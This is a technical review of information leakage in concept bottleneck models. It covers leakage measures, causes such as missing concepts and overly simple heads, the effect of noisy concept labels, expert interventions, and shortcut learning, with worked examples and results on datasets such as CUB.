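Leakage is even harder to measure in concept embedding models, because each concept is a vector. Park used vectors of 16 numbers, so ten bins per number would make $10^{16}$ cells, nearly all of them empty in any real dataset. Researchers then have to use other estimators, whose errors are harder to judge. The measures are therefore least certain for these models, which makes it harder to settle the dispute over whether they leak in a harmful way.

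Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid bins by training two classifiers. One predicts the label from the true concepts, the other from the true and predicted concepts together. Each classifier's average loss on $N$ examples serves as an estimate of the remaining uncertainty, and the difference between them estimates the leakage:

$$I(y;\hat{c} \mid c) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log q_1(y_i \mid c_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log q_2(y_i \mid \hat{c}_i, c_i)$$

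Here $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities that the classifiers give to the correct label. Unlike CTL, this quantity does not subtract what the predicted concepts have lost, and it can be computed for all the concepts together. In the example with four species, it would be 1 bit, while CTL is 0.

This estimate can be wrong because the classifiers are imperfect. On average, a classifier's loss equals the true uncertainty plus a gap that reflects how far it falls short of the best possible predictor. The estimate therefore equals the true leakage plus the gap of $q_1$ minus the gap of $q_2$. Suppose nothing leaks and the true uncertainty is 1 nat. If $q_1$, which sees only the true concepts, reaches a loss of 1.02, and $q_2$ does worse because of its extra inputs and reaches 1.10, the estimated leakage is −0.08, even though a true amount of information can't be negative. If $q_1$ is too simple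 for the task and only reaches 1.20, while $q_2$ stays at 1.10, the estimate is +0.10, and the model appears to leak when it doesn't.

Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on synthetic data in which they controlled the leak. They generated examples with 500 or 2,500 random features. The first $b$ features determined the true concepts, and the rest made up the leak. The researchers constructed the "predicted" concepts by mixing both groups of features, without training an encoder. They drew each label from five classes according to the true concepts and the leak. As $b$ rises, fewer features are left to leak, so the estimate should fall.

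It did fall in nearly all configurations, but how clearly it fell depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which adds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, gave the steadiest results. A neural network with one hidden layer did reasonably well when there was little noise. A random forest, which averages many separate trees, often gave negative estimates, and its estimates hardly changed with the amount of leakage. Two research groups using different classifiers could therefore report quite different leakage for the same model.

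The negative estimates all came from the smallest setting, and Makonnen and colleagues attribute them to noise and the limits of the implementation. This is plausible because, with 200 concepts and 70% of the 500 examples used for training, the second classifier has 400 inputs and only 350 examples to learn from.

These experiments are a more independent check than a comparison with interventions, because the researchers controlled the leakage themselves. But they test only whether the estimate moves in the right direction, without a known true amount to compare it with. Only one experiment, a preliminary one, used a trained model. The model was trained jointly with soft concepts, again on synthetic data, and the estimate fell as the weight on the concept loss rose, as expected. The measure has not yet been shown to work on real images.

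Makonnen and colleagues also suggest dividing the estimate by $I(y;x \mid c)$, the information about the label that the input provides beyond the true concepts. The ratio would be the share of this information that leaks. Computing it requires a third classifier, which introduces its own errors, and the ratio becomes unstable when the concept set is nearly complete because the denominator is then close to zero.

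Synthetic datasets could remove part of the uncertainty. Skirzyński and colleagues built one of 7,680 fictional robots, which a model must sort into "Glorps" and "Drents" by nine body parts, such as the shape of the head or feet. The researchers set the probability of each type given the body parts, so anyone testing a leakage measure can calculate how much uncertainty about a robot's type remains once the true concepts are known. They then need to estimate only how adding the predicted concepts changes that uncertainty.

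### Irrelevant concepts and shuffled labels

In *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025) use "leakage" differently, to mean decisions that relevant information does not support. Their measure, Irrelevant Concept Contribution, is meant to quantify how much a model depends on concepts that should not matter for the label. They used it to compare architectures, training strategies and decision methods. On commonly used datasets, they found that models could match the best accuracy using only relevant concepts that count in favour of the predicted class.

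With a linear head, each concept's contribution is easy to see. Park multiplies the head's weight for a concept by the difference between the concept's predicted probability and its average probability over the training images. For a photograph of a rose-breasted grosbeak, five of the eight largest contributions came from features the bird lacks, such as a solid belly pattern or a black bill. Someone judging relevance has to decide whether a missing feature counts, and that decision could change the result considerably.

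The approach suits cases like the worked example, where the model predicts $z$ from an irrelevant concept. It is less suited to cases where the concept is relevant but its value also encodes other information. For example, "black wing" is relevant to recognising a crow, so a large contribution from it looks legitimate even if its value also encodes the photograph's background.

The shuffled-label test checks whether a model can still predict the label when the concept labels no longer match the images. In the CIFAR-100 experiment described earlier, the label-free model could and the hard model couldn't. The test shows whether a design can carry label information without meaningful concepts, but not how much a model with proper concept labels leaks. A hard model's failure to predict the label is also weak evidence that it never leaks, since an encoder trained on random concept labels doesn't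 make the systematic errors that could carry the label in normal use.

Park also compares label accuracy from the model's own concepts with accuracy from the true ones. If the model's own concepts do better, they must contain extra information. Margeloiu and colleagues' knee experiment applies this kind of test and shows how it can miss a leak. The test exposed the leak in the joint models that used only one finding. The joint model that used all ten passes because it predicts severity much less accurately than the true findings do, but its concept errors may be masking a leak.

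### When the measure looks in the wrong place

A leakage score is informative only if it measures the values that the label prediction depends on. In Park's latent-class model, the head receives zeros and ones that the model samples from the predicted probabilities. The model then averages the head's predictions over ten draws for each of up to 200 latent classes.

With the worked example's outputs, a single draw provides only 0.06 bits of information about the label beyond what the true concept provides. But the average over many draws depends on the probability itself, so it differs between outputs of 0.95 and 0.75. A head trained this way could reach 75% accuracy where the true concept allows 50%. Park reports that tests found no leakage in the trained models, so they may not use this extra information. Still, measuring leakage in individual draws would underestimate how much information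 can get through.

The scores can entirely miss information that reaches the head through a side channel. Suppose a model's only concept unit outputs exactly $c$, and a separate connection passes $z$ to the head. The model predicts the label perfectly, but CTL, the oracle impurity score and the two-classifier estimate are all zero because the concept unit carries only $c$. Even a full intervention has no effect, since the predicted concept was already correct and the separate connection still passes $z$ to the head.

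Some existing designs may have a built-in path from the image to the label that bypasses the concepts. Energy-based concept models, as Park describes them, give a joint score to an image, a set of concepts and a label. A joint score does not by itself ensure that the image affects the label only through the concepts, so a test of the concept predictions could miss part of what the label depends on.

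## Which conditions make leakage worse?

Leakage helps a model most when the label depends on something none of its concepts describe. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images, using concepts such as tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts record. If the image contains any hint of spread, training can encode that hint in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then also erases the hint, and the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to the grade.

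### A missing concept

A complete concept set is one for which $I(Y;X \mid C) = 0$. The uncertainty that the true concepts leave about the label has two parts:

$$H(Y \mid C) = I(Y;X \mid C) + H(Y \mid X, C)$$

The first part is information that the input contains but the concepts miss, and only this part makes a concept set incomplete. The second is uncertainty that even the input can't resolve, such as disagreement between radiologists about the same x-ray.

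Suppose images vary in three independent properties, each present half the time, and the label is 1 when at least two are present. The concept vocabulary includes only two of the properties. Half the time, these two are both present or both absent, which settles the label. Otherwise the third property decides it, and the true concepts leave 1 bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty is therefore 0.5 bits, and the image could resolve all of it, so $I(Y;X \mid C) = 0.5$ bits.

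The best predictor that sees only the two true concepts is always right when they agree and right half the time when they differ, so its accuracy is 75%. Its AUC is the probability that it gives a random example with label 1 a higher score than a random example with label 0, counting ties as half. A tie occurs when the two concepts differ from each other in both examples, which happens in a quarter of pairs. The predictor orders every other pair correctly, so the best AUC is $1 - 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.875$.

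Mahinpei and colleagues ran this task with simulated data. A network given the true values of the two named concepts reached the highest possible accuracy, 75%, and the highest possible AUC, 0.875. (They mistakenly put the highest possible accuracy at about 83%.) A jointly trained bottleneck model with the same two concepts reached an AUC of 0.999. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible predictor on true concepts. By that definition, leakage was at least 15 percentage points, because the two-concept model was over 90% accurate at every concept weight $\lambda$ up to 0.1.

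To find where the extra information was, Mahinpei and colleagues measured how well each unit's output predicts the third concept. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | First unit | Second unit | Third unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three concepts named | 0.64 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Two named, no third unit | 0.75 | 0.74 | – |
| Two named, plus a free unit | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.4 ± 0.4 |

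The first row is the three-concept model described earlier, whose units leak a little even though no concept is missing. They leak more without the third concept. Leaving it out also made the two named units slightly worse at predicting their own concepts, with AUCs falling from more than 0.999 to 0.97 and 0.98.

The free unit, which had no concept label, did not consistently learn the missing concept as hoped. Its average AUC of 0.4 is hard to interpret because an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1. An AUC near 0 means the ranking is correct but reversed, and nothing in training determines whether an unlabelled unit's output rises or falls with the concept. The free unit may therefore have captured the missing concept in some runs. The named units did leak less about the missing concept than they did without the free unit.

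### Removing concepts on purpose

Parisini and colleagues tested four possible causes of leakage: missing concepts, weak concept supervision, concept encodings richer than the concepts themselves, and a head too simple to represent the true rule. They scored each model on concepts-task leakage (CTL) and interconcept leakage (ICL). They counted one model as leakier than another if both scores were clearly higher, or if one was clearly higher and the other was about the same.

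The missing-concepts test used five datasets with some concepts removed. The table shows how accurately a head could predict the label from the true values of the remaining concepts.

| Dataset | Concepts kept | All true concepts | Remaining true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-of-three task | 2 of 3 | 100% | 78.6% |
| dSprites (flat shapes) | 3 of 5 | 100% | 74.9% |
| 3dshapes (rendered objects) | 4 of 6 | 100% | 65.5% |
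| CUB (birds) | 22 of 112 | 100% | 83.6% |
| HAM10K (skin lesions) | 10 of 18 | 99.9% | 84.0% |

The first figure is above 75% because the concepts in this version are correlated, so the two that remain agree more often.

They then jointly trained models with soft concepts at low, intermediate and high $\lambda$ on each dataset. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, the models with missing concepts leaked more. Removing concepts lowered label accuracy at high $\lambda$ but hardly affected it at low $\lambda$, because leakage made up for the missing concepts. A developer who trains with a low $\lambda$ and checks only label accuracy would therefore have no sign that a concept is missing.

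### Why a larger concept weight is not enough

Weak concept supervision means a small $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage in Parisini and colleagues' models, but only down to a minimum above zero.

As in the earlier worked example, a model can shrink the gap between its outputs as $\lambda$ grows, so some leakage still lowers the total loss at any finite $\lambda$. Even raising $\lambda$ without limit would not eliminate leakage, because joint training then approaches sequential training, and Mahinpei and colleagues' digit experiment showed that sequential models can leak even though their training does not reward it.

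Setting the weight $\lambda$ very high also causes problems. On the two-of-three task with all concepts present, models trained at $\lambda$ = 10, 20 or 50 exceeded 90% label accuracy in only three of five runs at each setting. On 3dshapes, leakage in the soft models rose again, to well above its minimum. Parisini and colleagues therefore look for an intermediate range of $\lambda$, which differs between datasets and model types.

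### Encodings richer than the concepts

A yes-or-no concept needs only one bit, so any extra capacity in its encoding can carry other information. Parisini and colleagues found that models that pass logits had a higher minimum leakage than models that pass probabilities, and that raising the concept supervision weight $\lambda$ reduced leakage less in the logit models. Both leaked heavily when $\lambda$ was low, so the choice of encoding matters most when concept supervision is strong.

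Increasing $\lambda$ has a different effect on concept embedding models, which give each concept a vector. The leaked information disappeared from the concept probabilities, but the vectors carried more information about other concepts. The concept loss applies only to the probability, while the head receives the vector, so stronger supervision leaves most of the vector's content unconstrained. In the original tests of these models on CUB, removing up to 90% of the concepts left label accuracy almost unchanged. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that the concept scores these models display are not enough to reconstruct their predictions, and that the vectors hold the missing information about the species.

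Skirzyński and colleagues compared leakage across architectures. The average CTL was 0.052 for a standard bottleneck model, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.108 for a probabilistic model that also uses vectors. This order is consistent with vectors leaking more than single numbers, but each score comes from a single training run. Parisini and colleagues also warn that mutual information estimates for vectors can't be compared with those for single numbers, because the estimation error depends on the number of dimensions. An energy-based model scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

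### A head too simple for the rule

Designers often choose a linear head because people can read its weights. But a linear head adds up a separate contribution from each concept, so it can't represent a rule in which the effect of one concept depends on another. Joint training can then encode that dependence in the concept values.

Take two independent concepts, each present half the time, and a label that is 1 when exactly one of them is present. A linear head on the true values can get at most three of the four cases right. The encoder outputs in this table let it get all four:

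| Concepts present | Label | First output | Second output | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| First only | 1 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.35 |
| Second only | 1 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| Both | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

Every output is on the correct side of 0.5, and the head only has to check whether their sum exceeds 1.3. Replacing the outputs with the true values changes the sums to 0, 1, 1 and 2. The same head is then right only when neither concept is present, so accuracy falls from 100% to 25%.

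The concept set in this example is complete, so a better vocabulary would not help. The leakage score also depends on the measure used. CTL is at its maximum of 1 because neither true concept alone gives any information about the label, while either output alone determines it. A measure that conditions on both true concepts together, such as the two-classifier estimate, gives zero because the two true values already determine the label.

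Parisini and colleagues tested this cause by adding interactions between concepts to the labelling rules of three synthetic datasets and training models with linear heads. The models leaked more in 7 of 9 comparisons, and high concept supervision generally did not prevent it. The evidence is somewhat weaker than for missing concepts. For one dataset, the published rule amounts to "the third concept and at least one of the other two", which a linear head can represent exactly with weights of 1, 1 and 2 and a cut-off of 2.5. The reported 69% ceiling for a linear head on that task must therefore have another cause, such as a misprint in the rule or a failure in training.

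An overly simple head and a missing concept both lower accuracy from true concepts and increase leakage in the trained model. Parisini and colleagues suggest telling them apart by training increasingly flexible heads on the true concepts. If accuracy rises, the first head was too simple. If it stays low even with very flexible heads, the concept set is probably incomplete, although noisy labels would give the same result. Training a network without concepts shows how well the label can be predicted from the input.

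### How much of the image a unit can use

Leakage also depends on how much of the image can influence each concept score. If the unit for "black wing" can respond to the whole photograph, it can pick up the beak, the pose or the background, all of which help to identify the species. Saralajew and colleagues tested this on CUB by replacing a standard image network with one that computes each feature from a small patch. The accuracy of a classifier trained to recover the species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Adding joint training on the species labels raised the classifier's accuracy again and made the concept predictions less accurate.

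This was the largest effect of any design choice they varied. The type of concept value does not explain it, since both networks produced continuous scores. The result is about how much species information the scores contain, and a head might not use all of it.

### How often are concept sets incomplete?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are usually incomplete, because concept labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need. CUB, the standard benchmark, seems to be an exception, but the true concepts predict the species perfectly only because the usual version gives every image of a species the same concept labels, and each species has its own combination.

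Saralajew and colleagues trained several classifiers to predict the species from the original annotations, which describe individual photographs. The best was right 37.5% of the time, while widely used concept models report more than 70%. They treat 37.5% as a reference point rather than a strict limit, because the annotations contain errors and yes-or-no labels omit visible differences of degree. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that much of the reported accuracy comes from information outside the annotated concepts.

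Espinosa Zarlenga removed concepts from the usual version of CUB and found that models designed to limit leakage lost the most accuracy. With 22 of the 112 concepts, an independently trained model was 47.6% accurate. A hybrid model reached 73.3% with the same 22 concepts plus 500 free units and training to make good use of corrections. Missing concepts probably explain only part of the independent model's low accuracy, because Parisini and colleagues' head reached 83.6% from the true values of 22 concepts. The rest would come from errors in the predicted concepts, which lower accuracy more when fewer other concepts can compensate for them.

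The choice of concepts matters as well as their number. In *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a sequentially trained model reached 72.1% accuracy on CUB with 16 concepts, chosen to be informative and to overlap little, and 73.8% with all 112. Sixteen yes-or-no concepts can form 65,536 combinations, more than enough to give each of the 200 species its own. Part of the 72.1% may still come from information outside the 16 concepts, because sequential training doesn't rule out leakage, although the paper calls it a "zero-leakage protocol".

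Label-free models can have thousands of concepts, yet they still tend to be less accurate than unrestricted networks. Oikarinen and colleagues' original model was about four points less accurate than the standard network on ImageNet, and recent comparisons report much the same accuracy for it. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) lists 71.95% on ImageNet and 74.31% on CUB, and *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* lists 74.06% on CUB. Koh and colleagues' standard network reached 82.5% on CUB in 2020, though with a different image network.

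Such comparisons are only meaningful when both models use the same encoder. The 2025 paper's own concept model reached 80.3% on ImageNet, beating the older unrestricted network, but it used features from DINOv2, a newer image network, so the result doesn't show whether its concepts are complete. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) compare concept models with a linear classifier on the same encoder and still count the accuracy gap among the main problems of these models.

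Espinosa Zarlenga takes the accuracy gap as a sign that label-free concept sets are incomplete, but it is a rough sign because errors in the concept scores and heads that use only a few concepts per class also lower accuracy. Leakage raises accuracy and can hide missing concepts. When Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, and separately with terms from Roman law, linear concept models still exceeded 85% accuracy on a hundred-class version of ImageNet. This fits Srivastava and colleagues' proof that using enough random concepts causes no loss of accuracy when the concept scores and the head are both linear.

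## What do wrong concept labels do to the model?

Even a complete concept set needs correct labels, but annotators make mistakes and disagree about vague definitions. In CUB, the majority vote within each species settles these disagreements, but it also labels photographs with features they don't show. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, point out that training also adds errors. Developers routinely crop images at random, and a crop that cuts off the belly keeps the label "white belly".

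Labels from AI models also contain errors. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, had ChatGPT decide which CUB attributes each species has. They report that its answers agreed with the human labels only 21.8% of the time. Random guessing would match half of all yes-or-no labels, so this figure probably measures something narrower, such as overlap among the attributes marked present. A model trained on ChatGPT's labels identified 68.5% of the birds, compared with 74.3% for one trained on the human labels.

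### Flipping labels at random

To measure how much wrong labels harm the model, Park and colleagues flipped each concept label in the training data with a fixed probability. They trained the encoder and a linear head independently. They used two datasets, CUB and AwA2, the second of which has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes. In the table, "corrected" means the head received the true value of every concept at test time.

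| Flipped labels | CUB concepts | CUB species | CUB species, corrected | AwA2 concepts | AwA2 animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% | 78.5% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% | 78.1% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% | 75.3% | 41.9% |

With 112 concepts, a concept accuracy of 85.4% means about 16 errors per photograph, up from four. The corrected column shows that the head also gets worse, because it learned from the same flipped labels. At 40% noise, the model would do worse even with every concept corrected by a person than the clean model does with no corrections. Wrong species labels did much less harm. Flipping only the concept labels lowered accuracy almost as much as corrupting both kinds of label.

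Some of the lost accuracy probably comes from a mismatch between the encoder and the head. If 40% of labels are flipped, a well-fitted encoder gives a clearly visible feature a probability of 0.6 and a clearly absent one 0.4, but an independently trained head was trained on zeros and ones. Sequential training avoids this mismatch because the head learns from the encoder's outputs. At 30% noise, sequential training reached 47.0% task accuracy on CUB, compared with 23.3% for independent training at the same concept accuracy. At 40% noise, sequential training reached only 6.1%, so the mismatch can't explain the collapse at that level.

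### Which concepts suffer most?

The flipped labels were spread evenly over the concepts, but they reduced accuracy much more for some concepts than for others. Park and colleagues call a concept "susceptible" if its accuracy falls by more than the average, which was true of about 23% of concepts. At 40% noise, accuracy was 39.6% on the susceptible concepts and 98.6% on the rest. Accuracy below 50% suggests that the encoder had stopped detecting these features and was marking them absent by default.

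Rare concepts are especially vulnerable to wrong labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 birds have a certain feature. If 40% of the labels are flipped, 30 of those birds keep the label "present", while 380 birds without the feature gain it. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different random flips, mostly the same concepts were susceptible each time. These were also the concepts that mattered most. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights in the head were all susceptible.

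The first of the two remedies that Park and colleagues propose is sharpness-aware minimisation, which changes how the network learns. At each step, it moves the weights $w$ a small distance $\rho$ in the direction that most increases the loss $L$, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This approximately solves

$$\min_w \max_{\lVert \varepsilon \rVert \le \rho} L(w + \varepsilon)$$

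and favours solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. In a simplified linear model, they show that it works like a penalty on large weights and activations, which limits how far the network can bend to fit individual wrong labels. On CUB, it raised species accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2% at 20% noise and from 4.0% to 5.0% at 40%. With clean labels, the gain was larger, from 74.3% to 79.0%, so the method looks like a general improvement in training more than a specific cure for noise.

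In the second remedy, a person corrects concepts at test time, starting with those whose probabilities are closest to 0.5 (the highest entropy). At 20% noise, ten such corrections raised accuracy to 82.0%, compared with 62.1% for ten random ones. Combining both remedies gave 85.1% at 20% noise, but only 12.4% at 40%. These corrections were always right, whereas a real expert would make some mistakes.

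### A loss that relies less on the labels

Penaloza and colleagues change the concept loss instead. They borrow from preference optimisation, a method for training language models on pairs of answers when people prefer one of the two. In their version, the encoder draws a value $c'$ for each concept from its own predicted probabilities. The loss assumes only that the recorded label $c$ is better than $c'$, not that it is correct. In its simplest form, it is

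$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\log \pi(c \mid x) - \log \pi(c' \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi(c \mid x)$ is the probability the encoder gives to value $c$ for image $x$, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. If the draw matches the label, the difference is zero, the loss is constant and the encoder learns nothing. If the draw differs, the loss for a yes-or-no concept reduces to $-\log \pi(c \mid x)$, which is ordinary cross-entropy.

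Let $p$ be the probability the encoder gives to the recorded label. Cross-entropy pulls the logit towards that label with strength $1-p$. The new loss pulls with the same strength, but only when the draw differs from the label. This happens with probability $1-p$, so the average pull is $(1-p)^2$. When the encoder is undecided ($p = 0.5$), a flipped label pulls with strength 0.5 under cross-entropy and 0.25 under the new loss. Penaloza and colleagues prove that flipped labels therefore shift the gradient less from its noise-free value under the new loss than under cross-entropy.

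The theorem is weaker evidence of robustness than it sounds, because the new loss also weakens the pull of correct labels. For a clearly visible feature whose label is flipped with probability $\gamma$, cross-entropy settles at a predicted probability of $1-\gamma$. The new loss settles at the value $q$ where the two pulls balance:

$$(1-\gamma)(1-q)^2 = \gamma q^2$$

At 40% noise, the new loss gives a probability of about 0.55 instead of 0.60, and at 10% noise it gives 0.75 instead of 0.90. In this simple case, both losses put the feature on the correct side of 0.5, and the new loss only makes the model less confident. Lower confidence can be useful. When the researchers covered up a bird in one photograph, the model trained with cross-entropy gave "white underparts" a probability of 0.01, while the model trained with the new loss gave it 0.53.

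In experiments with jointly trained models, standard bottleneck models trained with the new loss lost the least label accuracy when 40% of concept labels were flipped at random. The table gives exact figures for a more realistic kind of error, in which a label had a 40% chance of moving to a related concept, such as brown wings instead of red.

| Concept loss | CUB species | CUB concept AUC | AwA2 animals | AwA2 concept AUC |
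|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 68.2% | 0.652 | 87.8% | 0.735 |
| Preference | 78.0% | 0.695 | 87.7% | 0.889 |

The last figure should be read with caution because it is higher than the 0.845 reported at 30% noise. On CUB, the new loss protected species predictions much better than concept predictions. As noise rose from 10% to 40%, species accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 78.0%, while concept AUC fell from 0.941 to 0.695.

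### Labels from foundation models

Many recent concept-based models get their concept labels from foundation models (large pretrained models) to avoid the cost of human annotation. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the concepts. They compared four models trained on machine-made labels with a standard bottleneck trained on reference labels. Every model used the same vocabulary, so that differences would not come from the choice of concepts.

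The tasks were to identify a red pill shape in computer-generated scenes (Shapes3d), predict the recorded gender of celebrities (CelebA) and identify birds (CUB). The label-free model learns from CLIP's similarity scores, while LaBo passes those scores straight to the head. A third model learns from LLaVA's yes-or-no answers to questions about images. The fourth uses Grounding DINO, which locates described objects in an image.

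Label quality varied widely. On CUB, 97% of the concepts Grounding DINO marked as present were correct, and it found 90% of the concepts that were present. On Shapes3d, CLIP did best overall but reached only 32% and 30% on the same measures, perhaps because the artificial scenes look unlike its training images. The table gives each trained model's F1 score for the final label, which combines precision and recall, followed by its concept AUC.

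| Source of concept labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| LLaVA | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
| CLIP, label-free | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| CLIP, LaBo | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

Several concept scores are far below 0.5, which is chance for an AUC. Either these models rank many concepts backwards or the measure is not a standard AUC, so it is safer to compare the scores with each other than with chance. Label accuracy is still a poor guide to concept quality. On CUB, the label-free model nearly matched the standard model's label score, but its concept scores were much worse. On CelebA, the model with the best concept scores tied for the lowest label score.

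### When the expert is wrong too

Most intervention experiments assume that the person who corrects a concept is always right. Park and colleagues deliberately inserted wrong values instead. Models trained on clean labels lost little accuracy from a few such mistakes, but models trained on noisy labels lost considerably more.

The common practice of entering 0 for any feature that isn't visible can do even more harm. A black tern with its wings hidden, for example, gets 0 for "black wing", although its wings are black. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) followed this practice when testing interventions on CUB photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly. The interventions should have changed nothing, but the error rose to more than seven times its original level. Koh and colleagues had avoided this problem by replacing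 a concept only when the relevant part of the bird was visible.

An intervention helps on average only if the expert is more likely to be right than the model. An expert who is right 80% of the time would do harm by overruling a model that is right about 97% of the time, but could help on the concepts where the model is close to guessing. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, build this comparison into training. Each concept predictor can answer "present", "absent" or "ask the expert". If asking has a cost $\kappa$, the ideal rule is to ask when

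$$\Pr(\text{model wrong}) > \kappa + \Pr(\text{expert wrong})$$

If asking the expert carries a penalty of 0.05 and the expert errs 20% of the time, the model should ask only about concepts it would get wrong more than 25% of the time. Training requires examples of the expert's answers, which Pugnana and colleagues simulated. They used experts with 60%, 80% and 100% accuracy on synthetic data, and the annotators' recorded uncertainty on CUB.

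### Does noise encourage leakage?

Errors in the concept labels are different from leakage, which is extra information in the concept predictions. If the chance of a flip depends only on the true concept $c$, the flipped label $\tilde{c}$ adds no information about the task label $y$ beyond what $c$ provides, so $I(y;\tilde{c} \mid c) = 0$. Debole and colleagues checked this with simulated concepts. Their leakage score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much better a linear classifier predicts the task label from predicted concepts than from true ones, averaged over growing sets of concepts that start with the least relevant. True concepts with random noise added scored 0.001, while values built from the task label scored between 0.58 and 0.96.

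CUB's majority vote produces a different kind of error, one that depends on the class label. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of two species, and stripes are visible in 90% of photographs of the first and 10% of the second. Knowing whether stripes are visible leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the species. After the vote, every bird of the first species is labelled "striped" and every bird of the second "not striped", so the concept label leaves no uncertainty. An encoder that learns to reproduce these concept labels has to output information about the species that the visible stripes don't contain.

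Random flips can also reduce how much leakage adds to the concept loss. In the earlier worked example, a leak through outputs only 0.02 apart added 0.02 nats. With 40% of labels flipped, the best outputs without leakage are 0.6 for "present" and 0.4 for "absent", and the loss is nearly flat around them. The encoder can then leak by outputting 0.65 or 0.55 for "present" and 0.45 or 0.35 for "absent", which adds only about 0.005 nats. This is about a quarter of the earlier increase, and the gap between outputs is five times as wide, so the head can distinguish them more easily.

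The joint models in Park and colleagues' study behaved as this argument predicts. At 40% noise on CUB, joint training gave lower concept accuracy than sequential training (57.3% against 85.4%) but much higher species accuracy (50.1% against 6.1%). The head learns from the encoder's outputs in both schemes, so joint training's advantage can't come only from the head adapting to concept errors. Leakage is the most likely explanation, although the study didn't measure it. Leakage would also explain why Penaloza and colleagues' joint models kept their species accuracy as their concepts got worse. A weaker concept loss may also contribute, since it gives the label loss more influence over the encoder, much as a smaller $\lambda$ would.

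Debole and colleagues measured leakage and found no direct correlation with annotation quality. On Shapes3d, the two CLIP-based models had leakage scores of 0.64 and 0.81, compared with 0.18 for the standard model, but the models with LLaVA and Grounding DINO labels scored only 0.14 and 0.06. On CUB, the standard model had the highest score, at 0.10. These results are weak evidence against a link, because a model that predicts labels badly can hardly outperform the true concepts, so its leakage score tends to be low. They also trained all their models sequentially, so the label loss could not encourage leakage in the encoder.

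The effect of wrong labels also depends on what information the model's design lets through the bottleneck. In Park's shuffled-label test on CIFAR-100, a stochastic model reached 5% accuracy, only slightly above the hard model and far below the label-free one.

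## When does a model reach the right label through the wrong concepts?

Even with correct concept labels, a model can predict the task label for unintended reasons. It can use extra information leaked through its concepts, rely on a coincidence in the training data, or combine concepts with the wrong meanings into the right label.

The cancer treatment model described earlier is an example of leakage, because its value for tumour grade also encodes hints that the cancer has spread.

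A spurious correlation holds in the training data but not in general. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) consider a bird classifier with background concepts such as "beach" and "grass". If most waterbirds in the training photographs stand on beaches, the head can learn to predict "waterbird" from "beach". The "beach" concept is accurately named and its value is correct, but the head uses it as a shortcut instead of the intended basis for the label. The shortcut gives right answers in training but fails when a waterbird stands in a field.

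A reasoning shortcut produces right labels from concepts with the wrong meanings. Researchers first studied it in neuro-symbolic models, which combine a neural network with logical rules. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If training only checks whether the car stops, the "red light" unit can respond to pedestrians as well as red lights while the "pedestrian" unit stays off. Every decision is still correct, but if an engineer adds a rule letting the car proceed in an emergency when no pedestrian is present, the car may drive on with someone in the road.

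### Leakage without a shortcut, and a shortcut without leakage

Leaked information can be a sound basis for a prediction. In the two-of-three task described earlier, the jointly trained model leaked the unnamed third property through the two named units. That property is part of the true rule, not a coincidental correlate of the label, so relying on it remains correct even if it becomes rarer or its link to the other two changes. However, the displayed concepts don't fully explain the prediction.

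Espinosa Zarlenga's defence of "benign" leakage starts from cases like this, where the concept set lacks something the task needs. The supporting bird experiments show that a leaky model can be accurate and respond well to corrections, but not that the leaked information is free of shortcuts. A background that helps in training also helps on test photographs from the same collection.

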